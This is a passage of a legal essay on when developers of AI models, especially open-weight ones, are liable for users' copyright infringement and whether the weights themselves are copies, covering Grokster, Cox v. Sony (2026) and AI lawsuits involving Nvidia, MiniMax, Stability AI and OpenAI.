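All nine justices agreed on the inducement rule. A company that distributes a product with the aim of promoting its use to infringe copyright is liable for the resulting infringement if its words or other active steps show that aim. It is liable even if the product also has lawful uses, according to the official summary on FindLaw. Someone must also have used the product to infringe. Knowing that customers infringe is not enough to make the company liable, and neither is ordinary business activity such as technical support or updates.

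The Court reconciled this with the Betamax case by reading that decision to bar judges from inferring that a company meant to encourage infringement merely because it sold a product with substantial lawful uses, knowing that some buyers would infringe. Judges may still consider direct evidence of the company's intent, and there was plenty of such evidence in *Grokster*.

Both companies had sought former Napster users, most of whom wanted free copyrighted music. StreamCast's staff wrote about capturing "the flood of their 32 million users" if a court closed Napster down. The company also drafted an advertisement that asked, "When the lights went off at Napster . . . where did the users go?" Grokster put hidden codes in its website so that people who searched for "Napster" would find Grokster. StreamCast's executives tracked how many songs by particular commercial artists were available through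 their software and wanted more copyrighted songs than their rivals had.

Neither company had tried to filter out infringing files. StreamCast had turned down another company's offer to help monitor infringement and had blocked the internet addresses of organisations it thought were monitoring its users.

Both companies also made their money from advertising, so their revenue rose with use, most of which was infringing. The Court said this would not have proved unlawful intent by itself but was significant alongside the other evidence.

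The Court set a similar limit on the missing-filter evidence in footnote 12 of its opinion. If a product has substantial lawful uses and there is no other evidence of bad intent, a court cannot hold the maker liable merely for failing to take steps against infringement. The justices thought such a ruling would come too close to abandoning the protection of the 1984 rule.

Footnote 12 of *Grokster* is hard to reconcile with Posner's rule in *Aimster*, under which a provider could lose just for skipping an affordable precaution. A developer that releases a general-purpose model without refusals is therefore not liable in copyright for that omission alone, provided it does nothing to promote infringement.

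The Supreme Court held that the studios had strong enough evidence for their claim against Grokster and StreamCast to go ahead, and it sent the case back to the lower courts without itself finding either company liable.

### What encouragement could look like in a model release

In *Copy That* (National Law Review, 2026), the law firm Robinson & Cole warned AI companies that marketing copy, tutorials, example prompts and default settings could read like a guide to infringement. Most of these have an equivalent in the file-sharing cases.

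Suppose a developer advertises an open-weight model as "uncensored". A plaintiff would compare this with StreamCast's pursuit of Napster users, but the comparison is weak if that word is the only evidence. Some people want an uncensored model because other models block discussion of suicide, drug doses or violent fiction. Former Napster users were a much narrower group, known mainly for infringing. The evidence would be far stronger if the developer promised the same service in ads aimed at customers of an app that a court had just closed for making fake nudes.

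Sample prompts can be more revealing because they show what the developer expects people to do. Aimster's tutorial used only copyrighted songs as examples of what to share, including some the record companies had already complained about, and Posner called it an invitation to infringe. The nearest equivalent is a model's download page that shows how to produce a famous cartoon character. A prompt for a picture in a living painter's style is more ambiguous because copyright does not protect style, although the picture might still copy parts of a particular work.

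A developer might also boast about its position on a leaderboard that ranks models by how readily they produce prohibited content. This would resemble StreamCast's effort to offer more copyrighted songs than its rivals, and Club Aimster, a paid service that listed the 40 songs most popular with its members, all of them copyrighted. But safety researchers could publish the same ranking to warn about weak safeguards, so a court would need to know who made the leaderboard and how the developer used it. The developer should not be held responsible for a ranking that someone unconnected to it compiled.

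Missing safeguards would count for little without evidence of this kind. But someone who removes safeguards, for example by training a model to stop refusing requests for fake nudes and uploading the result, has taken an active step, much as StreamCast did when it blocked outside monitors. The step is still ambiguous, because the same training may also remove refusals that annoy lawful users. The uploader's description of the modified model would probably settle what it was for.

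Evidence about revenue fits open-weight models worst. A developer that gives weights away usually earns nothing when someone runs them at home. It may gain reputation or investment from a high download count, but that is true of any popular model. An app operator who charges for each image is much more like Grokster, as is a hobbyist who sells access to a specialised variant.

The inducement rule is also easier to apply outside copyright than the rule about substantial lawful uses. Posner could use dress shops and drug deals as examples in *Aimster* because criminal law has long punished people who help others commit crimes. A court that asks whether a developer encouraged fraud does not have to estimate what share of the model's users are fraudsters or weigh the harm they do against the benefit to everyone else.

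### Whether developers would simply watch their words

One objection to an inducement rule is that developers will respond by choosing their words more carefully. If two companies published identical models, one with a reckless advertisement and the other with a bland technical description, only the first would be liable, even though the second model's victims would suffer just as much. Footnote 12 makes this worse, because a company that keeps quiet can also leave out safeguards without being liable for that alone.

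The justices partly answered this in *Grokster*. In the text that WIPO reproduces, they said the "preeminent but not exclusive" way to show a company's purpose was to prove that it had sent out an encouraging message. They relied on internal emails and on StreamCast's draft advertisements, although nobody had established that the company published the advertisements. A company that wants to profit from infringement therefore has to keep its purpose out of its own records as well as its public statements, which is difficult if it also has to instruct engineers, persuade investors and find customers.

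Later judges could read the rule as depending even less on what a company said. In a 2005 opinion, Judge Easterbrook summarised *Grokster* in passing as applying to a file-sharing system whose "principal object" is the dissemination of copyrighted material. On that reading, a court would look at the whole business, and careful advertising would not protect the company from liability.

Watching its words can also reduce the harm a company does, since it will probably reach fewer infringers if it cannot tell them what its product is good for. This reply is weaker for open-weight models, because people on forums quickly work out what a new model will do and tell one another, so the developer can reach the same audience without saying anything.

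The rule at least lets developers be honest about risks. Because knowledge of misuse is not enough for liability, a developer can test whether its model writes malware and publish the results without that counting as inducement. If knowledge were enough, its lawyers might advise against running the test.

The objection is therefore overstated for companies that want the unlawful use, since most of them will leave evidence of that intent. It is stronger for an anonymous hobbyist, who has no colleagues or investors to write to. It is strongest for a developer that does not want its model misused but fails to take easy precautions. That developer has no bad purpose to hide, and a court could hold it liable only under some version of the safer-design test.

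## The Supreme Court's current rule: Cox v. Sony Music (2026) and the AI lawsuits after it

*Grokster* dealt with companies that encouraged infringement. Other companies don't encourage it but keep serving customers they know are infringing. According to Ochoa, federal appeals courts had for over 50 years held such a company liable if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it. On 25 March 2026, the Supreme Court rejected that rule in *Cox v. Sony Music*, a case about an internet provider. Many of the lawsuits against AI companies had relied on the rule.

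### A billion-dollar verdict over internet access

Cox Communications sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Sony Music and other record companies hired a firm called MarkMonitor to detect illegal song sharing and trace it to IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. According to the US Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices in about two years.

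Cox sent a warning after the second notice about a subscriber. If more notices came, it cut off access until the subscriber responded, and later until they phoned. After 13 notices it could close the account. It closed only 32 accounts for infringement in those two years, but hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. The record companies also produced messages in which Cox employees complained about the notices and preferred to protect revenue. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 per cent of the infringement that MarkMonitor identified.

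A jury found Cox liable for infringing 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion, or just under $100,000 per work. Congress had created a safe harbour in 1998 for internet providers that close the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances", but an earlier court decision prevented Cox from using it. The Fourth Circuit upheld the finding of contributory liability because Cox had supplied a service to people it knew would use it to infringe. It rejected the jury's finding of vicarious liability and ordered a new calculation of damages.

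All nine justices of the Supreme Court agreed that Cox was not contributorily liable. Justice Thomas's opinion for seven of them sets the current rule. Twelve days later, the Court vacated a $46.7 million verdict against a Texas internet provider and told the appeals court to reconsider the case, according to JD Supra's *ISPs Off the Hook*.

### Two ways to prove intent

Thomas held that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement, and that a copyright owner can prove this intent in only two ways. The owner can show that the provider induced infringement by actively encouraging it through specific acts, or that the service is "tailored to infringement", which Thomas defined as not capable of "substantial" or "commercially significant" non-infringing uses.

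Cox had done neither. It never promoted infringement, it sent warnings, and people use the internet for many lawful purposes. Neither its knowledge of the infringement nor its failure to do more about it changed the result. The record companies objected that Congress would have had no reason to create a safe harbour for providers that were not liable in the first place. Thomas answered that the 1998 law only adds defences, and that it expressly stops courts from counting a provider's failure to qualify for the safe harbour against its other defences.

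For contributory copyright claims, the decision leaves the capability test and the inducement test in place but leaves hardly any room for the safer-design test. Judge Posner's rule in *Aimster*, which required a provider to show that preventing infringement would have cost too much, is hard to reconcile with the Court's refusal to base liability on knowledge and inaction. The rule in *Napster*, which required an operator to remove specific files it knew about, is similarly hard to reconcile with that refusal.

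The usage-mix test may survive in a weak form. Thomas took his definition of tailoring from Justice Ginsburg's separate opinion in *Grokster*, in which she weighed lawful copies against infringing ones. He didn't need to make that comparison because internet access would pass the test under any count. But he noted that the appeals court in the Betamax case had called infringement the machine's major use and that the Supreme Court had reversed it, which favours a lenient reading of the test.

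The word "tailored" could also mislead a court, because Thomas defines it by what people can do with the product. In ordinary speech, a hobbyist who fine-tunes an image model on one illustrator's drawings has tailored it to imitate her. Under Thomas's definition, the hobbyist would not be liable on this ground if the fine-tuned model had substantial lawful uses, such as drawing new scenes in a style that copyright does not protect. Thomas made the definition slightly less clear by adding that Cox "did not tailor its service to make copyright infringement easier", which sounds like a point about Cox's intent.

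### Aiding and abetting

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to limiting copyright owners to two routes to liability. In *Grokster*, the Court had said that the Betamax rule did not displace other forms of liability based on fault. Sotomayor pointed out that under the majority's rule a provider could, without being liable, knowingly sell a connection to a company whose website hosts only pirated works, or to a customer who says another provider has just cut him off for piracy. Cox's lawyer had conceded that the safe harbour would no longer have any effect.

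She would have asked whether Cox aided and abetted its subscribers. Under that common-law doctrine, a person who deliberately helps another commit a wrong shares liability for it. She relied on two recent Supreme Court decisions outside copyright law. Those decisions are closer precedents than *Cox* for cases of fraud, hacking or violence committed with an AI model.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the plaintiffs sued social media companies over an ISIS terrorist attack. They alleged that the companies knowingly hosted posts by ISIS and its followers that spread propaganda, recruited members and raised money, that the companies' algorithms recommended some of these posts, and that the companies did too little to find and remove them. The Court ruled for the companies. It held that an aider and abettor must consciously and culpably take part in the wrong to help it succeed. The companies had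 given ISIS no special treatment, and the link between running their platforms and the attack was too remote.

Mexico's government brought the other case, *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). It accused American gun manufacturers of aiding the illegal sales that supplied Mexican drug cartels. The Court had "little doubt" that some illegal sales took place and that the manufacturers knew it, but it ruled against Mexico. Mexico had not identified any particular illegal sale that the manufacturers helped with, and a plaintiff who makes a more general accusation has to show "pervasive, systemic, and culpable assistance". Mexico's complaint fell well short of that. The manufacturers sold to independent distributors, who sold to dealers. The manufacturers treated lawbreaking dealers no differently from honest ones, and Mexico did not show that they knew which dealers were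 supplying the cartels.

The developer of an open-weight model is in much the same position as the gun manufacturers. It knows that some people will use the model for fraud, but it doesn't know who they are, and it offers them the same file as everyone else. A fine-tuner or app operator often stands between the developer and these users, as the distributors did between the manufacturers and gun buyers. A victim of AI-written phishing emails would therefore have little chance of proving that the developer aided the fraud. A claim of aiding would be much stronger if the developer had knowingly helped a ransomware gang, at its request, make the model's malware harder to detect.

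A plaintiff might instead argue that the developer was certain the harm would happen, because the common law sometimes treats people as intending a result they know is substantially certain to follow from their actions. Sotomayor's example was someone who hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody with it. The developer of a very popular model can be practically certain that somebody will commit a crime with it. But the gun manufacturers could have been just as certain about their guns, and they won. Sotomayor read that decision as requiring much more specific knowledge.

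This requirement also decided the *Cox* case for her. A notice identified the connection used to infringe but not the person using it, who could have been anyone in the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Some of Cox's customers were smaller internet providers with thousands of users. Cox knew too little about individual infringers for a jury to infer that it meant to help them. The publisher of a set of weights usually knows even less, because nobody sends it a notice tied to a particular user.

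*Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson* do not settle every claim outside copyright. Both decisions applied common-law ideas to federal statutes, and state courts can read their own tort law differently. Plaintiffs can also sue for negligence instead of aiding and abetting. They would then argue that the defendant's own carelessness caused the harm, and would not have to prove that the defendant wanted to help a criminal. A fraud victim who could not show that a developer meant to assist the fraud might still argue that the developer was careless to publish the model without testing it. The safer-design test therefore remains available for other harms, even though *Cox* all but removes it from contributory copyright claims.

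### Whether the Court was right

Ochoa complains that the majority simply announced that there were no kinds of contributory infringement beyond the two the Court had previously recognised. Thomas cited Ginsburg's opinion in *Grokster*, but that opinion represented only three justices and does not contain the word "tailored". Ginsburg also never suggested that her two routes were the only ones. Ochoa notes that the rule Thomas rejected is almost identical to the Supreme Court's rule for trademarks. Under *Inwood v. Ives* (1982), a manufacturer is liable if it keeps supplying someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing a trademark. Ochoa expects defendants in trademark cases to attack that rule next.

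Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, think the decision reached the right result and gave courts a workable rule, though they concede that the majority mischaracterised earlier cases and "mangles the ordinary meaning" of intent. In their view, lower courts had confused the conditions of the safe harbour with the rules on liability, although Congress meant the safe harbour only to guarantee providers some protection while judges worked out those rules. They answer Sotomayor's example of a customer who admits to piracy by arguing that the power company, the telephone company and the shop that sells network cables would serve him too.

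That reply works for the shop, which sells a cable and never sees the customer again, but it is less convincing for a company that can stop serving someone at any time. Ochoa similarly distinguishes products from services: Sony could not tell which Betamax buyers would infringe and had no further dealings with them, whereas a service provider may learn about a particular user and has to decide whether to keep serving them. A better reason to excuse Cox, which Ochoa accepts, is that losing internet access is a disproportionate penalty for alleged copyright infringement, particularly for the rest of the household.

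Hardly anyone would suffer as much from losing an account with an image generator as from losing internet access. *Cox* may therefore be too lenient towards providers of hosted models, who can see a user's requests and close that user's account without disconnecting a family. The dispute matters much less for open-weight models because a developer that only posts a file has no continuing relationship to end. Ochoa's criticism therefore gives no reason to hold such a developer liable.

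### The claims that plaintiffs gave up

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, claiming among other things that the companies materially contributed to infringement by people using OpenAI's models. In June 2026 OpenAI asked the court to reject that claim without a trial, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times' contributory infringement claims fails under Supreme Court's standard* (2026). The newspaper then dropped the claim against OpenAI and proposed a new one against Microsoft alone, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026).

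With the new claim, the Times tried to use the "tailored" route. It alleged that Microsoft had built a computing platform exclusively for OpenAI, designed it to train OpenAI's models, and filled it with a disproportionate amount of the newspaper's work. According to Williams's *AI Litigation Tracker*, Microsoft objected that the Times had known enough to make this argument in 2024.

In August, Judge Stein dismissed the old claims against both companies with prejudice, so the newspapers cannot bring them again. He also refused to let the Times and the Daily News add their new theories against Microsoft because the request lacked good cause, according to the order quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*. He did not decide whether a platform built for one customer can be tailored to infringement.

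The newspapers would have struggled to answer that question. A platform tailored to one customer isn't necessarily tailored to infringement, since OpenAI could use the same computers to train on licensed text. The allegation that Microsoft chose the material was stronger, because it concerned what Microsoft did with the newspapers' articles.

Concord Music also dropped its secondary liability claims against Anthropic, and the publisher Ziff Davis dropped its contributory claim against OpenAI. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Cox Communications decision continues to wipe out contributory infringement claims* reports that the Advance Local Media plaintiffs did the same, and predicts that most of the remaining claims will go the same way. It also predicts that the "tailored" route will almost always fail, because AI tools can produce plenty of non-infringing work. That prediction is sound for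 claims against a whole model, but in the one AI case where the route has succeeded so far, the plaintiffs targeted something much smaller.

### Nvidia's scripts

Three authors sued the chipmaker Nvidia over the NeMo Megatron Framework, a software toolkit that companies use to build language models. The toolkit allegedly came with scripts that downloaded a dataset called The Pile and prepared it for training. The authors said The Pile contained pirated copies of their books.

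Nvidia (2026) argued in a brief that the toolkit was a general-purpose platform with substantial lawful uses. It said the authors' real complaint was that it knew what the toolkit could do and failed to stop customers from misusing it, and that *Cox* does not allow liability on that basis. Judge Tigar let the contributory claim go ahead on 5 May 2026. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) explains that the authors had targeted the scripts, not the whole toolkit. Taking the allegations as true, as a judge must at that stage, Tigar found that the scripts plausibly had no non-infringing use. The copyright blog Copyhype quotes a report that the scripts also met the inducement standard.

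The court reasoned the same way in the *Ricoh* patent case, where a disc drive's lawful uses did not excuse a separate part that had none. A defendant can therefore lose under *Cox* even if its product as a whole would pass the capability test. The Nvidia ruling is still a weak precedent. Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026) describes the books as one dataset within The Pile, so Nvidia may be able to show that customers had lawful reasons to download the rest.

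Model weights alone contain no such script. Some developers also publish their training code, which lets other researchers check and reproduce their work. If that code downloads pirated books, publishing it exposes the developer to a risk that developers who keep their code private avoid. The developer can reduce this risk by leaving the data download step out of the published code, but outsiders could then check less of the work.

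### Advertising and ignored complaints

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued two companies that operate as MiniMax over Hailuo AI, a hosted service that generates images and short videos. One defendant, the Singapore company Nanonoble, asked the court on 10 April to dismiss the contributory claim because of *Cox*, according to *AI companies lean on Cox opinion in seeking dismissal* (Robertson, 2026). The judge refused on 22 May.

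The judge held that the defendants' targeted advertising was enough to plead inducement. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), the defendants called Hailuo a "Hollywood studio in your pocket", advertised it on TikTok and Instagram with generated pictures of the studios' superheroes, and paid Instagram users to do the same. The law firm Offit Kurman adds that they sponsored tutorials showing how to make clips such as "Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in the park". These are some of the clearest examples of encouragement in any case since *Grokster*, and the developer of an open-weight model could make the same mistakes.

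Midjourney, which runs an image generator, denies doing this. In July it asked the court for judgment on the studios' contributory infringement claims, arguing that the studios had not alleged any affirmative encouragement, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). The studios answered that *Cox* does not protect a company that intentionally promotes infringement, as Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reported. Midjourney does not dispute that reading of *Cox*, so the disagreement is about what the company did.

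Midjourney said in its reply of 25 August that the studios were relying partly on the conduct of third parties, according to MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026). The judge had not yet ruled when Midjourney filed the reply. A decision on that point would matter to open-weight developers because users generate much of the publicity for a popular model by posting their favourite results. A user's picture of Spider-Man should not count against the developer, but it might if the developer reposted it to promote the model.

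Two other judges have let claims continue on grounds that fit *Cox* less well. Six days after the decision, a court in California let a photographer's company pursue its claim that X, formerly Twitter, ignored more than 100 notices about his pictures. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, the judge distinguished *Cox* because the company had at least tried to discourage infringement. That difference is real, but it is difficult to see why it should matter, since X allegedly knew about infringement and did nothing, and Thomas had just held that knowledge and inaction are not enough.

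Judge Chhabria allowed Entrepreneur Media's contributory infringement claim against Meta to proceed, in an opinion that mostly examined what Meta knew. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Chhabria denies Meta's motion to dismiss Entrepreneur Media's contributory infringement claim* (2026) notes that he did not cite *Cox*. The opinion is therefore weak evidence of how he would apply the new rule.

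If other courts follow the ruling on X, it will affect model-sharing sites that ignore complaints about a particular fine-tuned variant. Cotropia and Gibson also consider the position of hosting platforms unsettled. Ochoa expects such platforms to keep removing material on request, because the safe harbour also protects them against claims that require no intent.

### What is left for someone who only publishes weights

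Such a developer is in a stronger position than Cox was, because it has no subscribers to disconnect and a general-purpose model has obvious lawful uses. Thomas wrote about "services", and published weights are more like a product. But he took his rule from cases about video recorders and file-sharing software, which are also products, so a court would have little reason to give weights less protection.

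The developer has no duty under *Cox* to act on reports of infringement. It still has some reason to discourage infringement, because Thomas counted Cox's warnings and account closures as evidence that the company had not induced it. Licence terms that forbid infringement could also be evidence against inducement, even if the developer has no practical way to enforce them.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the record companies' appeal on vicarious liability, the separate theory that also counted against Napster. That theory depends on profit and control, not on knowledge or intent. The Fourth Circuit had rejected the vicarious claim against Cox because subscribers paid the same flat fee whether or not they infringed. Because the Supreme Court left vicarious liability alone, Ochoa predicts that copyright owners will rely on it more heavily. Courts often treat the power to terminate a user's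 access as sufficient control. A provider that hosts a model and charges for each image has that power and may earn money from each infringing image.

A developer that gives its weights away usually neither controls how people use them nor profits from infringement. A commercial licence might, for example, let the developer cancel a company's permission to use the model and collect a share of the company's revenue. A studio could then argue that the developer controlled the company's use of the model and profited from its infringement. The developer would answer that cancelling permission does not delete the company's copy of the weights. The studio could not make the same argument about a hobbyist who never signed anything and pays nothing. The writers who sued Nvidia also brought a vicarious infringement claim over its toolkit, but Judge Tigar dismissed it and left them free to try again,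 according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Fails to Escape Authors' AI Class Action Copyright Claims* (2026).

*Cox* also gives a developer no defence for its own copying. Two makers of adult films accuse Meta, which releases the open-weight Llama models, of downloading at least 2,396 of their films through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, to train AI. They also allege that Meta uploaded films to other users to speed up its downloads. Meta argued that the companies had not shown which models it trained on the films. The judge answered that they did not need to, because downloading and uploading the films would itself infringe copyright (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss*, 2026).

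## Stable Diffusion in court: when the weights themselves may be a copy

The adult-film companies accuse Meta of copying their films to train AI. A copyright owner can also argue that copying continues after training, because the finished weights contain protected works and the developer distributes those works with every download. That would be direct infringement, and the substantial non-infringing use test would be irrelevant because it only limits liability for what customers do. A shop that sells a disc containing a pirated film cannot defend itself by pointing out that the disc also holds a hundred home movies. Under US law, the owner would not have to prove that the developer knew about the copies or meant to infringe.

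Several lawsuits raise this argument about Stable Diffusion, an image model that Stability AI and Runway AI published for anyone to download. A group of artists and the photo agency Getty Images are suing in California, and Getty also sued in London. Evox Productions, a car photography company, alleges in another suit that Stability and others trained on at least 100,000 of its pictures, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*.

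### How a model memorises a work

Most training examples leave only a faint trace in a model's weights. An image model trained on millions of photographs of cats can draw a cat, but it usually cannot reproduce any one of the photographs. Sometimes, though, a model can reproduce a training example almost exactly, especially if the example appeared many times in the training data. This is called memorisation. Researchers test for it by extraction, which means prompting the model and comparing its output with the original.

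A language model writes one token at a time (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) and gives every possible next token a probability. If it gives each correct token a probability *q*, the chance that it will reproduce a passage of *n* tokens exactly is

*q*<sup>*n*</sup>.

For a passage of 50 tokens, the chance is about 60 per cent when *q* is 0.99, but less than one in a quadrillion when *q* is 0.5. If a model keeps producing the same long passage and the prompt did not supply it, the text therefore came from the weights rather than from luck.

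In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a lawsuit by book authors, an expert witness for Meta tested the company's open-weight Llama models with prompts designed to make them repeat their training data. No model produced more than 50 tokens from the authors' books, according to Clifford Chance's *AI and copyright*. The judge thought that amount, a sentence or two, was too little to matter.

The test covered only those authors' books, and more famous works may appear far more often in training data. Meta had also trained the models not to repeat certain text, and the 50-token figure does not show how much text they would reproduce if somebody undid that training.

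### The artists' case and the chief executive's boast

Sarah Andersen and two other artists sued Stability, Midjourney and the art-sharing site DeviantArt in early 2023. Judge Orrick dismissed most of their claims that October. He let them pursue the claim that Stability had copied their pictures for training, but told them to explain what they meant by "compressed copies" in the model. Their amended complaint added seven more artists, Runway as a defendant, and a claim that Stability had induced infringement by giving away two versions of Stable Diffusion.

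In *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd*, Judge Orrick of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the new claim go ahead on 12 August 2024. Stability had argued that it never encouraged anyone to infringe and that Stable Diffusion had substantial lawful uses, such as making pictures that resemble no particular artist's work. Orrick replied that this case was unlike the one about video recorders. The artists alleged that Stable Diffusion was built largely on copyrighted works and could not operate without invoking copies or protected parts of them. If so, it was plausible that Stability had designed it to facilitate infringement. He did not yet decide whether the reproduction of training pictures was deliberate or, as Stability said, a glitch.

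The artists relied partly on a remark by Emad Mostaque, then Stability's chief executive, that 100,000 gigabytes of pictures had been compressed into a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate any of those". ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Did comments by former Stability AI CEO Emad Mostaque* (2024) pointed out that Orrick also used the remark, together with academic papers on memorisation, to support the direct infringement claim against Runway.

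The boast cannot be literally true. LAION-5B, the dataset behind Stable Diffusion, listed about five billion images. If Stability trained on all of them, a two-gigabyte file has less than half a byte for each, too little to store one letter of ordinary text. But the file could hold close copies of a small fraction of the images. One of the papers the artists cited reported that Stable Diffusion 1.4 could reproduce some of its training images.

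The inducement claim looks much weaker since *Cox* limited the ways to prove intent. According to Stability, the artists did not dispute that Stable Diffusion has substantial lawful uses, which would stop them from arguing that it is tailored to infringement. The artists would then have to show that Stability actively encouraged infringement, but Mostaque's remark described the file without inviting anyone to copy.

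The inducement claim may also be redundant. Orrick distinguished Stable Diffusion from the Betamax because the artists alleged that the model contained protected works. If they prove that, they can sue Stability for distributing copies and hardly need the inducement claim. If they fail, Stable Diffusion looks much more like the Betamax. Orrick does not appear to have ruled on the claim since *Cox*. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sarah Andersen's copyright lawsuit, the 1st filed v. AI companies* (2026) reported that he had postponed the summary judgment hearing, at which he could decide claims without a trial, to 17 February 2027.

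### Whether numbers can be a copy

The artists have two theories of direct infringement based on the finished model: that it is itself an infringing work, and that distributing it infringes their distribution rights. Orrick did not have to rule on either, because Runway had not challenged a separate claim that it copied pictures for training. But he did comment on both, in a passage quoted by Barry Sookman (2024), a Canadian copyright lawyer. Both theories depend on whether the works are "contained, in some manner" in the model, and at that stage he did not see it as an obstacle that they would be stored as "algorithmic or mathematical representations".

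He was right not to dismiss the theories on that ground. A digital photograph is also a string of numbers that needs a program to turn it into a picture, and it can still be a copy. Under US copyright law, an object can be a copy even if people need a machine to reproduce the work from it.

A better objection is that weights produce nothing without a prompt, and the prompt may supply much of the copied text. If a user pastes in half a poem and the model completes a line, the user supplied most of the text. An extraction test can allow for this by using prompts that contain very little of the work, such as its title. If the model then produces the whole poem, nearly all of it must have come from the weights.

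The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argues in *Top Takeaways from Order in the Andersen v. Stability AI Copyright Case* (2024) that the comparison with video recorders fails because recorders did not come pre-loaded with protected works. This distinction is sound for any work that a plaintiff can extract from the model, but it assumes that Stable Diffusion contains the artists' own pictures, which they still have to prove.

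The theory could also make people other than the original developer liable. DeviantArt did not train Stable Diffusion, but it built the model into an image generator called DreamUp. Orrick let the direct claim against DeviantArt continue even though the artists had shown no DreamUp picture that copied their work. If weights contain protected works, anyone who copies the file may infringe, including a hobbyist who uploads a fine-tuned variant and a business that runs the original on its own servers. A model-sharing site might qualify for the safe harbour if it removes the file on request, but the hobbyist and the business probably would not.

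### Getty in California: watermarks as evidence

Getty first sued Stability in Delaware in February 2023 and refiled in California in August 2025. Stability asked the court to dismiss every claim except the one for copyright infringement. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's ruling of 23 April 2026 in *Getty Images (US), Inc. v. Stability AI, Ltd* therefore does not decide whether weights can be copies.

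Stable Diffusion sometimes puts a distorted version of Getty's watermark, a visible trace of its training data, on the pictures it makes. Getty claimed that Stability was knowingly providing false copyright information to help people infringe. Judge Thompson found that Getty had adequately alleged knowledge but not intent, because its complaint seemed to describe the watermarks as an accidental result of memorisation. She dismissed the claim but allowed Getty to amend it. Getty's trademark and unfair competition claims survived, since people who saw the watermark might think Getty was connected with Stability.

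Her reasoning about intent creates a problem for plaintiffs who want to prove both inducement and direct infringement. Evidence that a model memorised works by accident helps show that the weights contain copies, but it also suggests that the developer never wanted users to infringe. A plaintiff who expects to prove extraction may do better to rely on the direct claim alone.

The watermarks are also weak evidence that the model memorised particular photographs. The same mark appears on so many of Getty's pictures that a model could learn to draw it without memorising any of them.

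Judge Thompson treated the generated images as Stability's own goods and noted that users had paid for subscriptions. An image that someone makes at home with free weights is harder to call Stability's product, so the trademark claims may fit a hosted model better than an open-weight one. The court has set a jury trial for January 2028, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Getty Images v. Stability AI*.

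### Getty in London: no copy inside

The English High Court ruled on Getty's other case on 4 November 2025. Getty had dropped its training claim because it could not show that the training took place in the UK. Its remaining copyright claim relied on a rule against importing or distributing an "infringing copy". English lawyers call this secondary infringement, but it makes importers and distributors liable for their own acts, not for what users do.

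Under the English statute, an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion met this definition because training it in the UK would have involved unlawful copying. Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains that Getty did not claim the model stored its photographs. On Getty's reading, a model could be an infringing copy even if it retained no trace of any photograph.

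Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, can be an article, but held that it cannot be an infringing copy unless it is, or contains, a copy. Sidley's *UK First Copyright vs. AI Decision* (2025) quotes her finding that the model "has never consisted of or contained a copy" of Getty's works. Stability's use of copies to produce the model made no difference. She also noted that there was no evidence that the model had memorised any specific work.

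The judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025 because reasonable lawyers could disagree about what the statute means, according to Chambers' *Copyright and AI remain in focus for 2026*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that the case went to the Court of Appeal in 2026.

Getty's reading would be worse for open-weight developers than a rule about memorisation. A developer can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates from its training data and trying to extract works before release, but once the weights are finished, it cannot change how it made them. Under Getty's reading, a developer would risk liability for letting British users download its weights but not for hosting the same model abroad, because the High Court held that using a model on a foreign server does not import it into the UK, whereas downloading it could.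 Under *Cox*, by contrast, giving up control of a model tends to protect its developer.

### Munich: lyrics inside the model

A week after the London ruling, a German court appeared to reach the opposite conclusion. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, had sued OpenAI over song lyrics. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court found two acts of reproduction, one when the model memorised the lyrics and another when it delivered them to a user.

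OpenAI's models could reproduce the lyrics almost word for word, so the judges reasoned that the lyrics must be stored in the models. They compared this to lossy compression, which shrinks a file by discarding some of its detail. According to Hogan Lovells, the court thought it irrelevant that the models held the lyrics only as probabilities. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the probabilities for memorised text were often close to 100 per cent. At that level, even a long passage is likely to come out intact.

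OpenAI also relied on a German exception that permits copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The court accepted that the exception covers preparing training data, but held that it does not cover lyrics that remain in the finished model, because keeping them there does not contribute to the analysis.

The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. GEMA showed that people could get the lyrics out of the model, while Getty did not allege that the model contained its photographs. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith might have found a copy if she had seen evidence like GEMA's. She was also applying a rule about imported articles, whereas the Munich judges were deciding what counts as reproduction. The English ruling therefore gives weak support to a developer whose model reproduces a work on request.

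The Munich ruling was not final when Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reported that OpenAI planned to appeal. The court acknowledged that training data is hard to remove from a model but expected OpenAI to prevent further infringement. Bird & Bird suggests filtering outputs, buying licences or retraining later versions.

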